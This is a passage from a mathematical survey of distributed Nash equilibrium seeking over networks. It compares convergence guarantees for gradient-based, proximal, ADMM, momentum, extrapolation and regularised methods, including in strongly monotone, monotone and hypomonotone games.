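In the Euclidean proofs, averaging had to remove disagreement faster than the gradient steps created it, so a poorly mixing network required small steps. Under dominance, wrong guesses push a player's decision away by at most αᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓᵢⱼE, while the curvature of the player's own cost pulls it back by αᵢμᵢE. Both effects are proportional to αᵢ, so which one is larger does not depend on the step size, and averaging only has to avoid increasing the largest error. The step limit 1/ℓᵢᵢ prevents a player from overshooting in its own cost. The players do not need the Perron–Frobenius weights that Bianchi and Grammatico used on one-way networks.

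For the three firms, ℓᵢᵢ = 3, so any step below 1/3 is safe on any strongly connected network. The Euclidean proof by Bianchi and Grammatico allowed only 0.0377 on the path, about a ninth of this. The eigenvalues of the firms' update on the path show the difference in speed near the equilibrium:

| Step α | γ | Rounds to halve the distance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0377 | 0 | 32 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 8 |
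| 1/3 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 1/3 | 0.8 | 43 |

The larger step makes the method about four times as fast, but a large γ can cancel the gain.

The inequalities in the proof hold up to αᵢ = 2/(ℓᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓᵢⱼ). For the firms, this bound is 0.4, the same as their actual limit under full information. With N firms, the full-information limit is 2/(N + 2). It drops below 1/3 exactly when N exceeds 4 and dominance fails.

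Davydov and colleagues place this result in a wider theory that defines monotonicity for norms other than the Euclidean one. When each decision is a single number, their condition for monotonicity in the largest-entry norm amounts to row dominance. The choice of norm matters when F is monotone but not strongly so. In the earlier two-player game with F(x, y) = (y, −x), which is monotone in the Euclidean sense, every gradient step moves away from the equilibrium. If F is monotone in the largest-entry norm, gradient steps are nonexpansive in that norm for step sizes up to one over the largest diagonal entry of the Jacobian.

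Davydov and colleagues also allow a different weight for each coordinate, and the same idea extends the network theorem. It is enough that some positive numbers ηⱼ satisfy

μᵢηᵢ ≥ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓᵢⱼηⱼ for every i.

The proof then divides every error about player j's decision by ηⱼ. Averaging combines only guesses about the same player, so it still cannot increase the largest scaled error. The rows (1, −2) and (−0.3, 1) are not both dominant, but they satisfy the weighted condition with η = (3, 1). The players do not need to know the weights, because the step limit stays the same. No choice of weights works for a market with five or more firms, because the condition fails for the firm with the smallest ηᵢ.

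*Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics* (2023) gives a related test for continuous-time play with full information. The test uses a gain matrix formed from each player's own contraction rate and the strength of the interactions between players. If all eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially in some norm.

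### Power control in an optical network

Nguyen and colleagues tested the algorithm on channels that share an optical network. Each channel sets its signal power between 0.2 and 2 milliwatts to balance the price of power against its signal-to-noise ratio. The other channels' signals add to its noise.

In the six-channel case, the theorem allowed steps from 0.07 to 0.13, depending on the channel. To compare the new algorithm with the 2022 one, Nguyen and colleagues used a one-way ring and gave all channels the same step. The new theorem then allowed a step of 0.07, while the 2022 theorem allowed 0.0006. The new algorithm converged much faster, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute mainly to the larger permitted step, so the comparison reflects the step limits in the proofs more than the algorithms themselves.

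They also ran 1,000 simulations with varying parameters and networks, and stopped each run once the decisions changed by less than 10⁻⁷ in a round. The average numbers of rounds were:

| Channels | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,454 | 8,624 | 21,050 |
| 20 | 12,926 | 20,446 | 49,958 |

The counts are almost inversely proportional to 1 − γ, the fraction of each update that the players carry out. In these tests, keeping part of the old state only slowed the players down.

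The six-channel example is a weak test of whether players can learn about one another. The interference coefficients are about 0.00007, while each channel's own coefficient is between 0.1 and 0.5. If every channel ignored the others, it would still choose a power within 0.3% of its equilibrium value and, with a step of 0.07, settle in fewer than 100 rounds. Much of the time in networked play probably goes into averaging, because each channel mixes its own power with its neighbours' outdated guesses about it.

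### Convergence rate and changing networks

Nguyen and colleagues leave the convergence rate and changing networks to future work. The Krasnosel'skii–Mann bound limits how much a round can still change the state, but not how far the state is from the equilibrium.

If every player's inequality is strict, the same norm gives a linear rate, even with γ = 0. Davydov and colleagues prove that, with full information, each step then shrinks the largest error by a constant factor. On a network, the improvement takes time to spread. Let δ > 0 be the smallest value of αᵢ(μᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓᵢⱼ) over all players, and let w be the smallest positive weight in W. Let E now be the largest error in any decision or guess, relative to the equilibrium.

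1. After one round, the error in every player's own decision is at most (1 − δ)E.
2. One round later, anyone who listens to player j has averaged j's improved decision into its guess, so the error in that guess is at most (1 − wδ)E.
3. The improvement travels one link further in each round and shrinks by at most a factor of w each time. If the network has diameter D, all errors are at most (1 − wᴰδ)E after D + 1 rounds.

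For the firms' path with α = 1/3, w = 1/3, D = 2 and δ = 1/3. The largest error falls to at most 26/27 of its previous value every three rounds, so it halves within 57 rounds. The Euclidean proof guaranteed halving within 98 rounds, though in a different norm.

The argument also covers changing networks that are strongly connected only when their links are combined over every B consecutive rounds, provided that all positive weights, including those that players give their own vectors, are at least w. The improvement in player j's decision then reaches at least one more player every B rounds. After (N − 1)B + 1 rounds, the largest error is at most 1 − w^((N−1)B)δ times its initial value, and the step limit is still 1/ℓᵢᵢ.

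In the earlier example where the path's two links take turns, the error halves within 165 rounds if all weights are 1/2. The earlier game that diverged when players kept swapping their weights is not a counterexample, because each player's gradient has a coefficient of only 0.1 on that player's own decision and 1 on the other player's.

Franci and colleagues similarly follow the largest and smallest guesses along the network to show that stubborn players still reach agreement. Their equilibrium theorems require shrinking step sizes and assume strict monotonicity, or a slightly weaker property, instead of dominance.

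The guaranteed rate can be extremely low on large networks. On a one-way ring of 20 players with weights of 1/2, wᴰ is about 0.000002. But the players do not use w or D to choose their steps, so a low guaranteed rate does not itself slow them down.

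## How fast the methods converge

When a method converges linearly, the players need a fixed number of rounds to halve their distance to the equilibrium, however close they already are. The number of rounds grows with the condition number κ, the number of players N and the mixing factor σ. The methods differ in how steeply it grows, and in how much of that growth comes only from loose bounds in the proof.

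### Full-information benchmarks

With the best step size, the proof for projected gradient play bounds the squared error after k steps by a term of order exp(−k/κ²). Rates of this kind omit constant factors in the exponent. The bound is exact in the earlier two-player game with pseudo-gradient (μx + y, μy − x). In that game, μ = 0.1 gives κ ≈ 10, and the distance to the equilibrium halves every 139 steps.

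Extragradient-type methods converge at the rate exp(−k/κ). The basic version takes a trial step, evaluates the gradients at the trial point, and uses them to step from the original point. Each iteration therefore requires two gradient evaluations and two projections. Tatarenko and Nedić credit this rate to Nesterov and Scrimali, whose method also underlies Acc-GRANE.

Operator extrapolation, which Kotsalis, Lan and Li published in 2022, reaches the same rate with one gradient and one projection per step. It predicts the next gradient from the last two:

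x(k+1) = proj(x(k) − α[F(x(k)) + λ(F(x(k)) − F(x(k−1)))]).

If the bracket were equal to F(x(k+1)), strong monotonicity would shrink the squared distance by a factor of 1 + 2αμ in every step, with no overshoot term. The prediction error is the latest change in F minus λ times the change before it, so each change enters the proof twice, in consecutive steps and with opposite signs. Adding the inequalities for all steps, with weights that grow by a factor of 1/λ per step, cancels most of these terms. For α = 1/(2L), the Lipschitz condition bounds the rest. With λ = 1/(1 + 1/κ), the squared distance after k steps is at most 2λᵏ times its initial value.

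In the two-player game, this guarantees that the distance to the equilibrium halves about every 15 steps in the long run. It actually halves every two to three steps, because extrapolation works well in games where play mostly circles the equilibrium.

### The accelerated direct method

Tatarenko and Nedić's 2025 paper adapts operator extrapolation to networks. In round k, player i does the following:

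1. It averages the estimate vectors it holds and receives: ẑᵢ(k) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ(k).
2. It computes its gradient at the average, ∇ᵢJᵢ(ẑᵢ(k)), and adds the correction λ[∇ᵢJᵢ(zᵢ(k)) − ∇ᵢJᵢ(ẑᵢ(k−1))].
3. It moves its own decision from ẑᵢᵢ(k) by α against this sum and projects the result onto Ωᵢ.
4. It keeps the averaged guesses for everyone else.

The correction compares the player's gradients just before and just after its last step. The player already has the earlier gradient from the previous round, so each round takes two new gradients, one projection and one exchange of messages.

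The convergence theorem requires a connected undirected network, symmetric weights, Lipschitz gradients and restricted strong monotonicity of F on the whole space. Restricted strong monotonicity is weaker than the usual assumption, but the proof with M_α covers the same games because it also compares states only with the equilibrium.

For small α, the theorem shrinks the squared distance by a factor of about 1 + ε per round, where

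ε ≈ μα/N − (1 + ‖I − W‖²)ℓ²α².

The best α is of order μ/(Nℓ²), which gives a squared error of order exp(−k/(κ′²N²)) with κ′ = ℓ/μ. This expression omits the network's effect on the rate. One of the theorem's limits on α also contains the factor 1 − σ², so the guaranteed rate gets worse when information spreads slowly through the network.

### Checking the published comparison

Tatarenko and Nedić compare this rate with those of GRANE and the direct method, which averages estimates and takes gradient steps without a disagreement penalty. The table's second column gives their figures, and the third gives the rates that follow from the sharper bounds in this literature, again without network-dependent factors.

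| Method | Squared error in the 2025 comparison | Squared error from sharper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| GRANE | exp(−k/(κ′⁶N⁶)) | exp(−k/(κ⁴N²)) |
| Direct method | exp(−k/(κ′⁴N³)) | exp(−k/(κ²N)) |
| Accelerated direct method | exp(−k/(κ′²N²)) | the same |

The first two figures in the middle column come from Tatarenko and Nedić's 2019 paper, where the direct method does its averaging and gradient computation in parallel. For GRANE, the improvement comes from Pavel's bound on the restricted monotonicity constant m. At the best gradient weight, m is about μ²λ₂/(N(L + ℓ)²), and GRANE's guaranteed factor is 1 − m²/K².

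For the direct method with averaging first, the improvement follows from M_α. When α is small, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with rows (A, B) and (B, C) is about A + B²/(A − C). Here B is about ασ(L + ℓ)/√N and A − C is about 1 − σ², so

ρ ≈ 1 − (2αμ − α²S)/N, with S = L² + σ²(L + ℓ)²/(1 − σ²).

The best step is α = μ/S, which gives ρ ≈ 1 − μ²/(NS). Since ℓ is at most L, S is at most 4L²/(1 − σ²), and therefore

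ρ is at most about 1 − (1 − σ²)/(4Nκ²).

The neglected terms can change the constant but not the order. For the three firms, the approximation gives 0.983, and the exact minimum is 0.986. Bianchi and Grammatico do not expand their rate in κ.

The 2025 paper uses L for the Lipschitz constant of the extended pseudo-gradient, which is called ℓ here. It also says this number is a Lipschitz constant of F, which is wrong in general. For the three firms, the Lipschitz constant of F is 5, while ℓ is only 3.32. The 2019 paper correctly states that the Lipschitz constant of F can exceed ℓ by a factor of up to √N. The error does not affect the rate, because that part of the proof uses only the extended pseudo-gradient.

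The difference between the constants affects the comparison, since a rate in κ′ looks better than the same rate in κ. But κ′ is at least κ/√N, so κ′²N² is at least κ²N. Even in the most favourable case, the accelerated method's guarantee only matches the order of the guarantee from M_α.

For the firms, the 2025 theorem allows a step of about 0.00087 and guarantees that the distance halves within about 2,460 rounds, up to a constant factor at the start. The bound from M_α guarantees halving within 98 rounds without acceleration. The accelerated bound loses a factor of N because its formula for ε divides the gain μα by N but not the loss from overshooting. In M_α, both are divided by N.

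Even the single factor of N in M_α's rate comes partly from the proof. If every player averages equally with everyone else and there are no constraints, the mean estimate follows full-information gradient play with step α/N. With α = Nμ/L², the squared distance of the mean from the equilibrium is multiplied by at most 1 − 1/κ² each round, whatever N is. The proof using M_α does not cover such large steps because they create a lot of disagreement, even though the next round of averaging removes all of it.

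### What the correction term leaves out

The correction in the accelerated direct method contains less information than the one in operator extrapolation. Under step 4, zᵢ(k) and ẑᵢ(k−1) contain the same guesses about the other players and differ only in player i's own decision. The correction therefore measures how player i's last move changed its gradient and contains no information about how the other players moved.

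In the three-firm market, the correction is 3λ times the firm's own last step, and it slows the firm down. On the path with α = 0.1, the basic algorithm near the equilibrium halves the remaining distance about every 15 rounds. With the correction and λ close to one, this takes 18 rounds. The largest step size for which the firms still converge also falls, from 0.87 to about 0.24.

The loss is clearer in the two-player game because each player's gradient there depends mainly on the other's decision. When μ = 0.1, α = 0.198 and both players weight the two estimate vectors equally, the basic algorithm halves the distance every 139 rounds and the accelerated one every 134. For small μ, the correction changes the long-run factor by much less than 1/κ², so the accelerated method cannot reach the exp(−k/κ) rate in this game.

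The players could restore the missing information by basing the correction on the difference between their gradients at two successive averages, ẑᵢ(k) and ẑᵢ(k−1). The correction would then include everyone's moves. In this example, the mean would follow full-information operator extrapolation exactly, with half the step size, and the distance could again halve within three rounds. Each round would also need only one new gradient. On a network that mixes slowly, successive averages also change because messages arrive late, so this version would need its own proof.

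In Tatarenko and Nedić's simulations with 20 and 40 players on random tree networks, the accelerated method converged faster than GRANE and the older direct method. They do not report the step sizes used, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the correction. In a separate test with 20 players, the accelerated method slowed down as the condition number rose, as their theorem predicts.

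### Solving a small problem in every round

The proximal-point method, described earlier, replaces each gradient step with a small minimisation that penalises large moves. Its guarantee depends on the same restricted monotonicity constant m as GRANE's. Bianchi, Belgioioso and Grammatico (2019), in *A fully-distributed proximal-point algorithm for Nash equilibrium seeking with linear convergence rate*, give a version for games without shared constraints. Each player moves its guesses about the others halfway towards the network average before the minimisation. If one of the three firms then expects its rivals to produce sᵢ in total, its new decision is

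y = (xᵢ + aᵢ + α(bᵢ − sᵢ))/(2 + 3α),

or zero if this is negative. Here xᵢ is the firm's last decision, aᵢ is the weighted average of its own and its neighbours' entries for that decision, and α is the weight of the firm's cost relative to the penalties.

The weighted distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + m/2 per round. With the best α, m is at least about λ₂/(4Nκ²), where λ₂ is now the second-smallest eigenvalue of I − W. This guarantee therefore has the same order in κ and N as the one from M_α. For the firms, the distance is guaranteed to halve within 263 rounds. Bianchi and colleagues prove that their rate is better than GRANE's when m is small, and better than Acc-GRANE's when the augmented map's Lipschitz constant exceeds one.

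Bianchi and colleagues also ran the proximal method on ten mobile sensors, each balancing its own target against staying close to the others. With the largest steps the theorems allow, GRANE and the 2019 direct method were far slower than the proximal method. When they made all the step sizes 100 times larger, every method sped up, but the proximal method was still orders of magnitude faster. They did not test the version of the direct method that averages first. They argue that extra local computation is usually worthwhile, because wireless messages take a lot of time and energy.

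### Multipliers and momentum

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) uses accumulated past disagreement to bring the players' estimates into agreement. In the version by Salehisadaghiani and colleagues, each player keeps a second vector with N entries and adds to it, in every round, a multiple of its current disagreement with its neighbours. The player subtracts this vector when it updates its estimates, so the correction grows while the disagreement persists. The method is called inexact because it replaces the full minimisation of standard ADMM with a projected gradient step. Each round requires one gradient, one projection and one exchange of messages.

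Salehisadaghiani and colleagues prove convergence with constant steps under strong monotonicity, but not a linear rate. They show that the squared disagreement and the squared violation of the optimality conditions both shrink faster than 1/k. This result does not bound the distance to the equilibrium after a given number of rounds.

In a simulation by Salehisadaghiani and colleagues of 15 users sharing a wireless network, ADMM was about 100 times faster than a gossip method with diminishing steps. This is little evidence of how ADMM compares with other constant-step methods, since diminishing steps alone would make the gossip method slow. A second test used 20 firms with very unequal costs and a condition number of almost 700. The theorem required a penalty weight of about six million, which the researchers found conservative. Smaller weights generally sped up convergence, but the method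 did not converge when the weights were too small. For the three firms on a path, the theorem's conditions require a gradient step below 0.0001.

Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction β of a player's last move to the new one. Of the modifications, it adds the least work per iteration, because it requires no extra gradients or messages. How much it helps depends on the game. For the three firms with full information, the best step size without momentum multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most 3/7 ≈ 0.43 per iteration. With the best combination of step size and momentum, the factor is about 0.23 in the long run.

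In the two-player game, momentum slows convergence, by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β) for small μ. Play circles the equilibrium, so the last move always points slightly outwards. With β = 0.5 and the best step size, halving the distance to the equilibrium takes about 420 steps, compared with 139 without momentum. Nguyen and two colleagues proved geometric convergence for heavy-ball play on changing networks, but such a theorem does not imply that momentum makes convergence faster.

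The next table lists the cost of each method that has a linear rate, with its guarantee for the three firms on the path.

| Method | Work per player and round | Message exchanges per round | Guaranteed rounds to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method, averaging first | one gradient, one projection | 1 | 98 |
| Proximal point | one minimisation | 1 | 263 |
| Acc-GRANE | two gradients, two projections | 2 | 276 |
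| Accelerated direct method | two gradients, one projection | 1 | 2,460 |
| GRANE | one gradient, one projection | 1 | 54,000 |

These figures compare the convergence rates that the proofs guarantee, not the methods' actual speeds. With α = 1/3, far outside the range covered by the proof that uses M_α, the basic algorithm halves the distance to the equilibrium about every eight rounds.

### How fast could any method be?

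Tatarenko and Nedić describe operator extrapolation as optimal under full information, so methods on a network should also need at least order κ rounds. The best upper bound above is of order Nκ²/(1 − σ²). Tatarenko and Nedić leave lower bounds for distributed methods in this class of games to future work.

A simple protocol shows that the upper bound is not the best possible. The players could relay one another's exact decisions instead of averaging. On a network with diameter D, everyone then knows the full joint decision after D rounds, and the players can take one full-information step. With operator extrapolation, they need on the order of Dκ rounds. On a path of N players, this is Nκ, while the M_α bound grows like N³κ². For the three firms, even plain gradient play with relaying halves the distance within 16 rounds, compared with the 98 that M_α guarantees for averaging.

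Relaying requires players to know an upper bound on D and agree on when each step begins, and one lost message can leave a player with outdated data. Averaging doesn't need this schedule, but its slow guaranteed rates are not a necessary result of the players' lack of information.

*Optimal Algorithms for Decentralized Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2022) proves lower bounds on communication and local computation for a related problem, on both fixed and changing networks, and gives algorithms that match them. In that problem, each node holds one part of a map, and the nodes together solve the variational inequality for the whole map. A game fits this form if player i's part has that player's gradient in slot i and zeros elsewhere. The lower bounds need not hold for games, however, because the hardest examples in the wider class may not have this structure. For games with aggregate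 costs, *Distributed Variable Sample-Size Gradient-response and Best-response Schemes for Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) called the optimal communication complexity without noise an open question. Its algorithm keeps the geometric rate per iteration by using k + 1 rounds of communication in iteration k, so the total number of rounds grows like k².

Other limits concern the amount of information in a message. *Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Solving Two Classes of Non-cooperative Games* (Nekouei, Nair and colleagues, 2017) considers players who communicate with system nodes over noisy channels. Finding an equilibrium to accuracy ε requires distinguishing among as many points as fit in the decision set with more than 2ε between any two. The channels carry a limited number of bits per iteration, so this takes a minimum number of iterations. The bound covers every game in a very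 broad class and does not use κ or σ.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Logarithmic Bit Rates over Digital Channels*, derive a threshold for how coarsely players can round their messages and still converge linearly to the exact equilibrium. For two types of rounding, the threshold is log₂(O(nd)) bits per transmission, where n is the number of players and d the dimension of the decisions. This threshold applies to their algorithm, so another method might need fewer bits.

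## Games that are monotone but not strongly monotone

In some games F is monotone, but only with μ = 0. The standard example is a two-player zero-sum game in which the first player's cost is convex in its own decision and concave in its opponent's. F is then monotone, but neither player's cost need have any curvature in that player's own decision. The earlier game with costs xy and −xy is of this kind, and its play circles the equilibrium.

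In other games, F does not change along some directions. Suppose the three firms have economies of scale, so that producing xᵢ costs 8xᵢ − ½xᵢ², and each can produce at most 6 units. Each firm's gradient is then total output minus 6, so every way of dividing 6 units among the firms is an equilibrium.

Without strong monotonicity, the dynamics are no longer guaranteed to move towards an equilibrium, and nothing is left to offset the errors in the players' estimates. In the proof with the disagreement penalty, the first entry of the matrix M, cμ/N, becomes zero while the off-diagonal entries do not, so no gradient weight c makes M positive definite.

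The second problem can make players who would otherwise circle the equilibrium move away from it. When the two players of the zero-sum game follow the networked flow ż = −Rᵀ**F**(z) − gΔz over a single link of weight 1, each reacts to a slightly outdated estimate of the other. Their distance to the equilibrium then grows exponentially for every coupling gain g, though a larger g slows the growth. At g = 1 the distance doubles about every 7 time units.

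### The gap function

When there are many equilibria and no lower bound on the pull towards them, the distance to an equilibrium is hard to bound. Rates for monotone games therefore usually refer to the gap function

G(y) = max over x in Ω of ⟨F(x), y − x⟩.

G is never negative, because choosing x = y gives zero. If y is an equilibrium, monotonicity gives ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≤ ⟨F(y), y − x⟩ ≤ 0 for every x, so G(y) = 0. For the firms with economies of scale, G(y) = (T − 6)²/4, where T is the total output at y.

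A small gap also means that no player can gain much by deviating. Tatarenko and Nedić show this as follows. Let G(y) ≤ ε < 1, let z be any point of Ω, and put x = y + √ε(z − y), which lies in Ω by convexity. The definition of the gap gives √ε⟨F(x), z − y⟩ ≥ −ε, so ⟨F(x), z − y⟩ ≥ −√ε. Replacing F(x) by F(y) changes the left side by at most L√ε‖z − y‖². If d is the largest distance between two points of Ω, then

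⟨F(y), z − y⟩ ≥ −(1 + Ld²)√ε for every z in Ω.

Each player's cost is convex in its own decision, so at y no player can lower its cost by more than (1 + Ld²)√ε. Therefore y is an approximate equilibrium of order √ε.

This bound is looser than necessary for costs. Suppose player i moves from yᵢ towards zᵢ while the others stay at y. After a fraction t of the way, the cost falls at a rate of at most ε/t, by the definition of the gap. By convexity, the rate also never exceeds its initial value m. Integrating the smaller of these two limits shows that the player saves at most ε(1 + ln(m/ε)) when m > ε, and at most ε otherwise. If the three firms produce 7 units in total, with a gap of 0.25, the new bound is at most 1.04, while (1 + Ld²)√ε is about 162. A firm can actually save at most 0.5.

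### A rate for weighted averages

Tatarenko and Nedić prove a convergence rate for the accelerated direct method in monotone games. The conditions are those of their linear-rate theorem, except that F need only be monotone on the whole space and the decision sets must be bounded. The step sizes decrease like 1/kᵃ, where a is slightly above 1/2. The rate applies to a weighted average of all the decisions played so far, with round k weighted in proportion to 1/kᵃ⁺ᵇ for a small b > 0 such that a + b < 1. The gap of this average is of order 1/k^(1−a−b), or 1/k^(1/2−δ) for any small δ > 0.

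To see how the proof controls disagreement among the players' estimates, fix a comparison point x in Ω. Let p be the distance in the stacked space between the mean estimate and x, and let q be the size of the disagreement.

1. If all players agreed on the mean estimate z̄, monotonicity would give ⟨F(z̄), z̄ − x⟩ ≥ ⟨F(x), z̄ − x⟩. The right side is the quantity in the gap function.
2. Disagreement lowers this bound by at most 2ℓpq + ℓq².
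3. For any ζ > 0, the product 2ℓpq is at most ζp² + (ℓ²/ζ)q².

Under strong monotonicity, the term μp²/N would absorb ζp² for a small, fixed ζ. Without that term, the proof lets ζ shrink over time, slightly more slowly than the step size α. The q² terms then carry a factor αℓ²/ζ, which tends to zero, so they eventually become smaller than the disagreement that averaging removes in each round. The p² terms carry the factor αζ, which falls faster than 1/k. The proof multiplies the inequality for round k by 1/kᵇ, and because these multipliers decrease with k, each round leaves a fraction of about b/k of p² to cover the p² terms.

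After some finite round T, all terms except the gap terms cancel. The first T rounds contribute a constant because the decision sets are bounded. Dividing this constant by the total weight, which grows like k^(1−a−b), gives the rate.

Tatarenko and Nedić warn that a small δ leads to a large T and therefore a large constant. With their parameters, T exceeds 10²⁰ rounds for δ = 0.05.

A shorter argument avoids this and works even for the basic algorithm, which averages first and uses no correction term. If the players' initial estimates lie in the bounded decision sets, all later estimates do too, so p and the gradients stay bounded. Each gradient step creates disagreement of order α and averaging shrinks what is already there, so for slowly falling steps q is also of order α. The damage per round, αpq, is then of order α². Adding up the rounds bounds the gap of the α-weighted average by a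 constant times

(1 + Σα²)/Σα.

With steps proportional to 1/√k, this is of order ln k/√k. The rate therefore does not depend on the correction term.

With full information, extragradient methods and operator extrapolation reach a gap of order 1/k, also for averages, and no method that uses only gradients can improve on this order in general. Both keep a constant step size because the losses from consecutive steps largely cancel. On a network, a constant step would also keep creating disagreement, so the proofs for networks use shrinking steps, whose sum grows only like √k. Networked players could still reach a gap of order D/k, where D is the network's diameter, by relaying exact decisions as described earlier.

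Tatarenko and Nedić call their rate the first for distributed methods in merely monotone games. However, Lei, Shanbhag and Chen had already proved a rate of the same order for aggregative games, even with noisy gradients, in *A Distributed Iterative Tikhonov Method for Networked Monotone Aggregative Hierarchical Stochastic Games* (2023).

Tatarenko and Nedić simulated games with 20 and 40 players, each choosing two numbers, and computed the gap of the averaged decisions for δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.25. Convergence was slower for the larger δ, consistent with the theorem. Their test games use F(x) = CᵀCx + b, where C has two equal rows. The Jacobian CᵀC is symmetric, so F is the gradient of a convex function with flat directions. Plain gradient play with a small constant step converges in such games when players have full information. The simulations therefore do not test the method on games where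 gradient play circles instead of converging.

### Adding friction to the gradient flow

Gadjov and Pavel, in *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes*, change the dynamics so that the decisions themselves converge. Their method, Heavy Anchor, gives each player a second state rᵢ that follows its decision with a delay. With full information and no constraints, the dynamics are

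ẋ = −F(x) − β(x − r),

ṙ = η(x − r),

where β and η are positive. The state r is a weighted average of past decisions. If play moves in a circle, this average lies inside the circle, so the term −β(x − r) pulls play inwards.

This converges for every monotone F that has an equilibrium and for every positive β and η. For the proof, let

V = ½‖x − x*‖² + (β/2η)‖r − x*‖².

The rate of change of V is −⟨x − x*, F(x) − F(x*)⟩ − β‖x − r‖², which is never positive. V can stay constant only while x = r. In that case r is constant, so x is too, and F(x) = 0.

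For the zero-sum game with costs xy and −xy, take η = 5/9 and β = 4/9, and start both x and r at (1, 0). The distances from the equilibrium are:

| Time | Plain flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.04 |

In the long run, the distance falls like e^(−t/3). Gadjov and Pavel conjecture that these parameters give the best rate that holds for all quadratic games where F never shrinks distances. But in this game, η = β = 1/2 gives a faster decay rate of 1/2.

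With suitable parameters, taking finite steps along the modified flow gives the optimistic gradient method, which is operator extrapolation with λ = 1.

### When monotonicity fails by a bounded amount

Gadjov and Pavel also cover some games that are not monotone. F is hypomonotone with constant h ≥ 0 if

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ −h‖x − y‖² for all x and y.

It is inverse Lipschitz with constant s if

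‖x − y‖ ≤ s‖F(x) − F(y)‖ for all x and y.

The second condition rules out flat directions, so F has at most one zero. Strong monotonicity implies this condition with s = 1/μ. The two are equivalent when F is the gradient of a convex function, but the second condition also covers some games with rotation that are not strongly monotone. For example, F(x, y) = (y, −x) satisfies it with s = 1 although μ = 0.

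With full information, the modified flow converges if F is Lipschitz and meets both conditions with hs < 1, β lies between h and 1/(hs²), and η is small enough. The proof compares x with the point y that solves

y + F(y)/β = r.

The point y is the result of a proximal-point step from r. If r changes slowly, x settles near y, while r moves towards x. In a monotone game, the inverse Lipschitz condition makes the proximal step shrink distances by a factor of at least √(1 + 1/(βs)²), even if F only rotates, and this restores the pull towards the equilibrium.

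For quadratic games, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian give sharper conditions. If none has a negative real part, any positive β and η work. For every eigenvalue u + iv with u < 0, the parameters must satisfy

−u < β < (u² + v²)/(−u),

0 < η < −(β + u) + √((β + u)v²/(−u)).

One example is a game with three players whose costs are x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₃x₁. Here F = (x₂, x₃, x₁), h = 1/2 and s = 1, and the Jacobian of F has eigenvalues 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. The plain flow spirals outwards from the equilibrium at zero. The quadratic conditions and the general argument both require β between 1/2 and 2. With β = 1, the quadratic conditions allow η up to 0.366, which is the exact limit, while the general argument allows only 0.125.

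### The modified flow on a network

Under partial-decision information, each player keeps a delayed copy of its whole estimate vector, and the coupling term −gΔz is unchanged. If Rᵀ**F** is monotone, the players reach an equilibrium for any positive β, η and g. As shown earlier, this assumption fails in any game with linear gradients that depend on other players' decisions.

Gadjov and Pavel's main network theorem replaces this assumption with the Lipschitz, inverse Lipschitz and hypomonotone conditions on F. The permitted range for β shrinks by a factor of N, η must again be small enough, and gλ₂ must exceed a threshold that depends on the game and the other parameters. The pull restored by the proximal step offsets the estimation errors, as strong monotonicity did in the earlier proofs.

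For the zero-sum game over one link, the parameters that worked with full information should be halved, because the mean estimate moves only half as fast. With η = 5/18 and β = 2/9, the long-run rates are:

| Coupling gain g | Plain flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grows at rate 0.099 | shrinks at rate 0.036 |
| 10 | grows at rate 0.012 | shrinks at rate 0.150 |

The theorems can require much larger coupling gains. In Gadjov and Pavel's simulations with ten players on a ring, the general theorem required a gain of 1,668 in one quadratic game and 15,057 in another. Their theorem for quadratic games lowered these to 1,517 and 7,739. In a third game, the general theorem did not apply, and the theorem for quadratic games required a gain of about 2.2 million. Gadjov and Pavel describe the general theorem's conditions as conservative.

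### Strict monotonicity and regularisation

If F is strictly monotone, the pull toward the equilibrium is positive at every other point but may become arbitrarily weak nearby. On a bounded decision set, the pull has a positive minimum outside any small ball around the equilibrium. Shrinking steps make the disagreement vanish, and if their sum is infinite, the decisions eventually enter every such ball and stay there. Koshal and colleagues proved convergence with probability one for strictly monotone aggregative games on networks. The argument gives no convergence rate, because the minimum pull can shrink arbitrarily fast as the ball gets smaller.

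Tikhonov regularisation adds (ν/2)‖xᵢ‖² to each player's cost, which changes the pseudo-gradient from F(x) to F(x) + νx. The new pseudo-gradient is strongly monotone with constant ν, so the regularised game has a unique equilibrium y(ν). As ν tends to zero, y(ν) tends to the original game's least-norm equilibrium.

To see why, let x* be any equilibrium of the original game and write y for y(ν). Adding the two variational inequalities and using monotonicity gives

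ν⟨y, x* − y⟩ ≥ ⟨F(y) − F(x*), y − x*⟩ ≥ 0.

Hence ‖y‖² ≤ ⟨y, x*⟩, so the norm of y is at most that of x*. By continuity, every limit of y(ν) as ν → 0 is an equilibrium of the original game, and no other equilibrium has a smaller norm. In the regularised game, each of the firms with economies of scale produces 6/(3 + ν), which tends to 2, so regularisation selects the equal split.

The players could solve the regularised game for one ν, reduce ν and start again. Kannan and Shanbhag, in *Distributed Computation of Equilibria in Monotone Nash Games via Iterative Regularization Techniques* (2012), instead developed schemes that reduce ν while the players take their steps:

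x(k+1) = proj(x(k) − αₖ[F(x(k)) + νₖx(k)]).

In the zero-sum game, steps of αₖ = 1/k^0.6 and regularisation weights of νₖ = 1/k^0.3 reduce the distance to about 2% of its starting value within 100 rounds. Without regularisation, the iterates do not converge in this game, even with shrinking steps.

Lei and colleagues extended this to aggregative games on networks that may change from round to round. They assume bounded decision sets, a monotone and Lipschitz F, doubly stochastic weights, and networks that are connected over time, though not necessarily in every round. They use αₖ ≈ 1/kᵃ and νₖ ≈ 1/kᵇ, with a > 1/2, b < a and a + b < 1.

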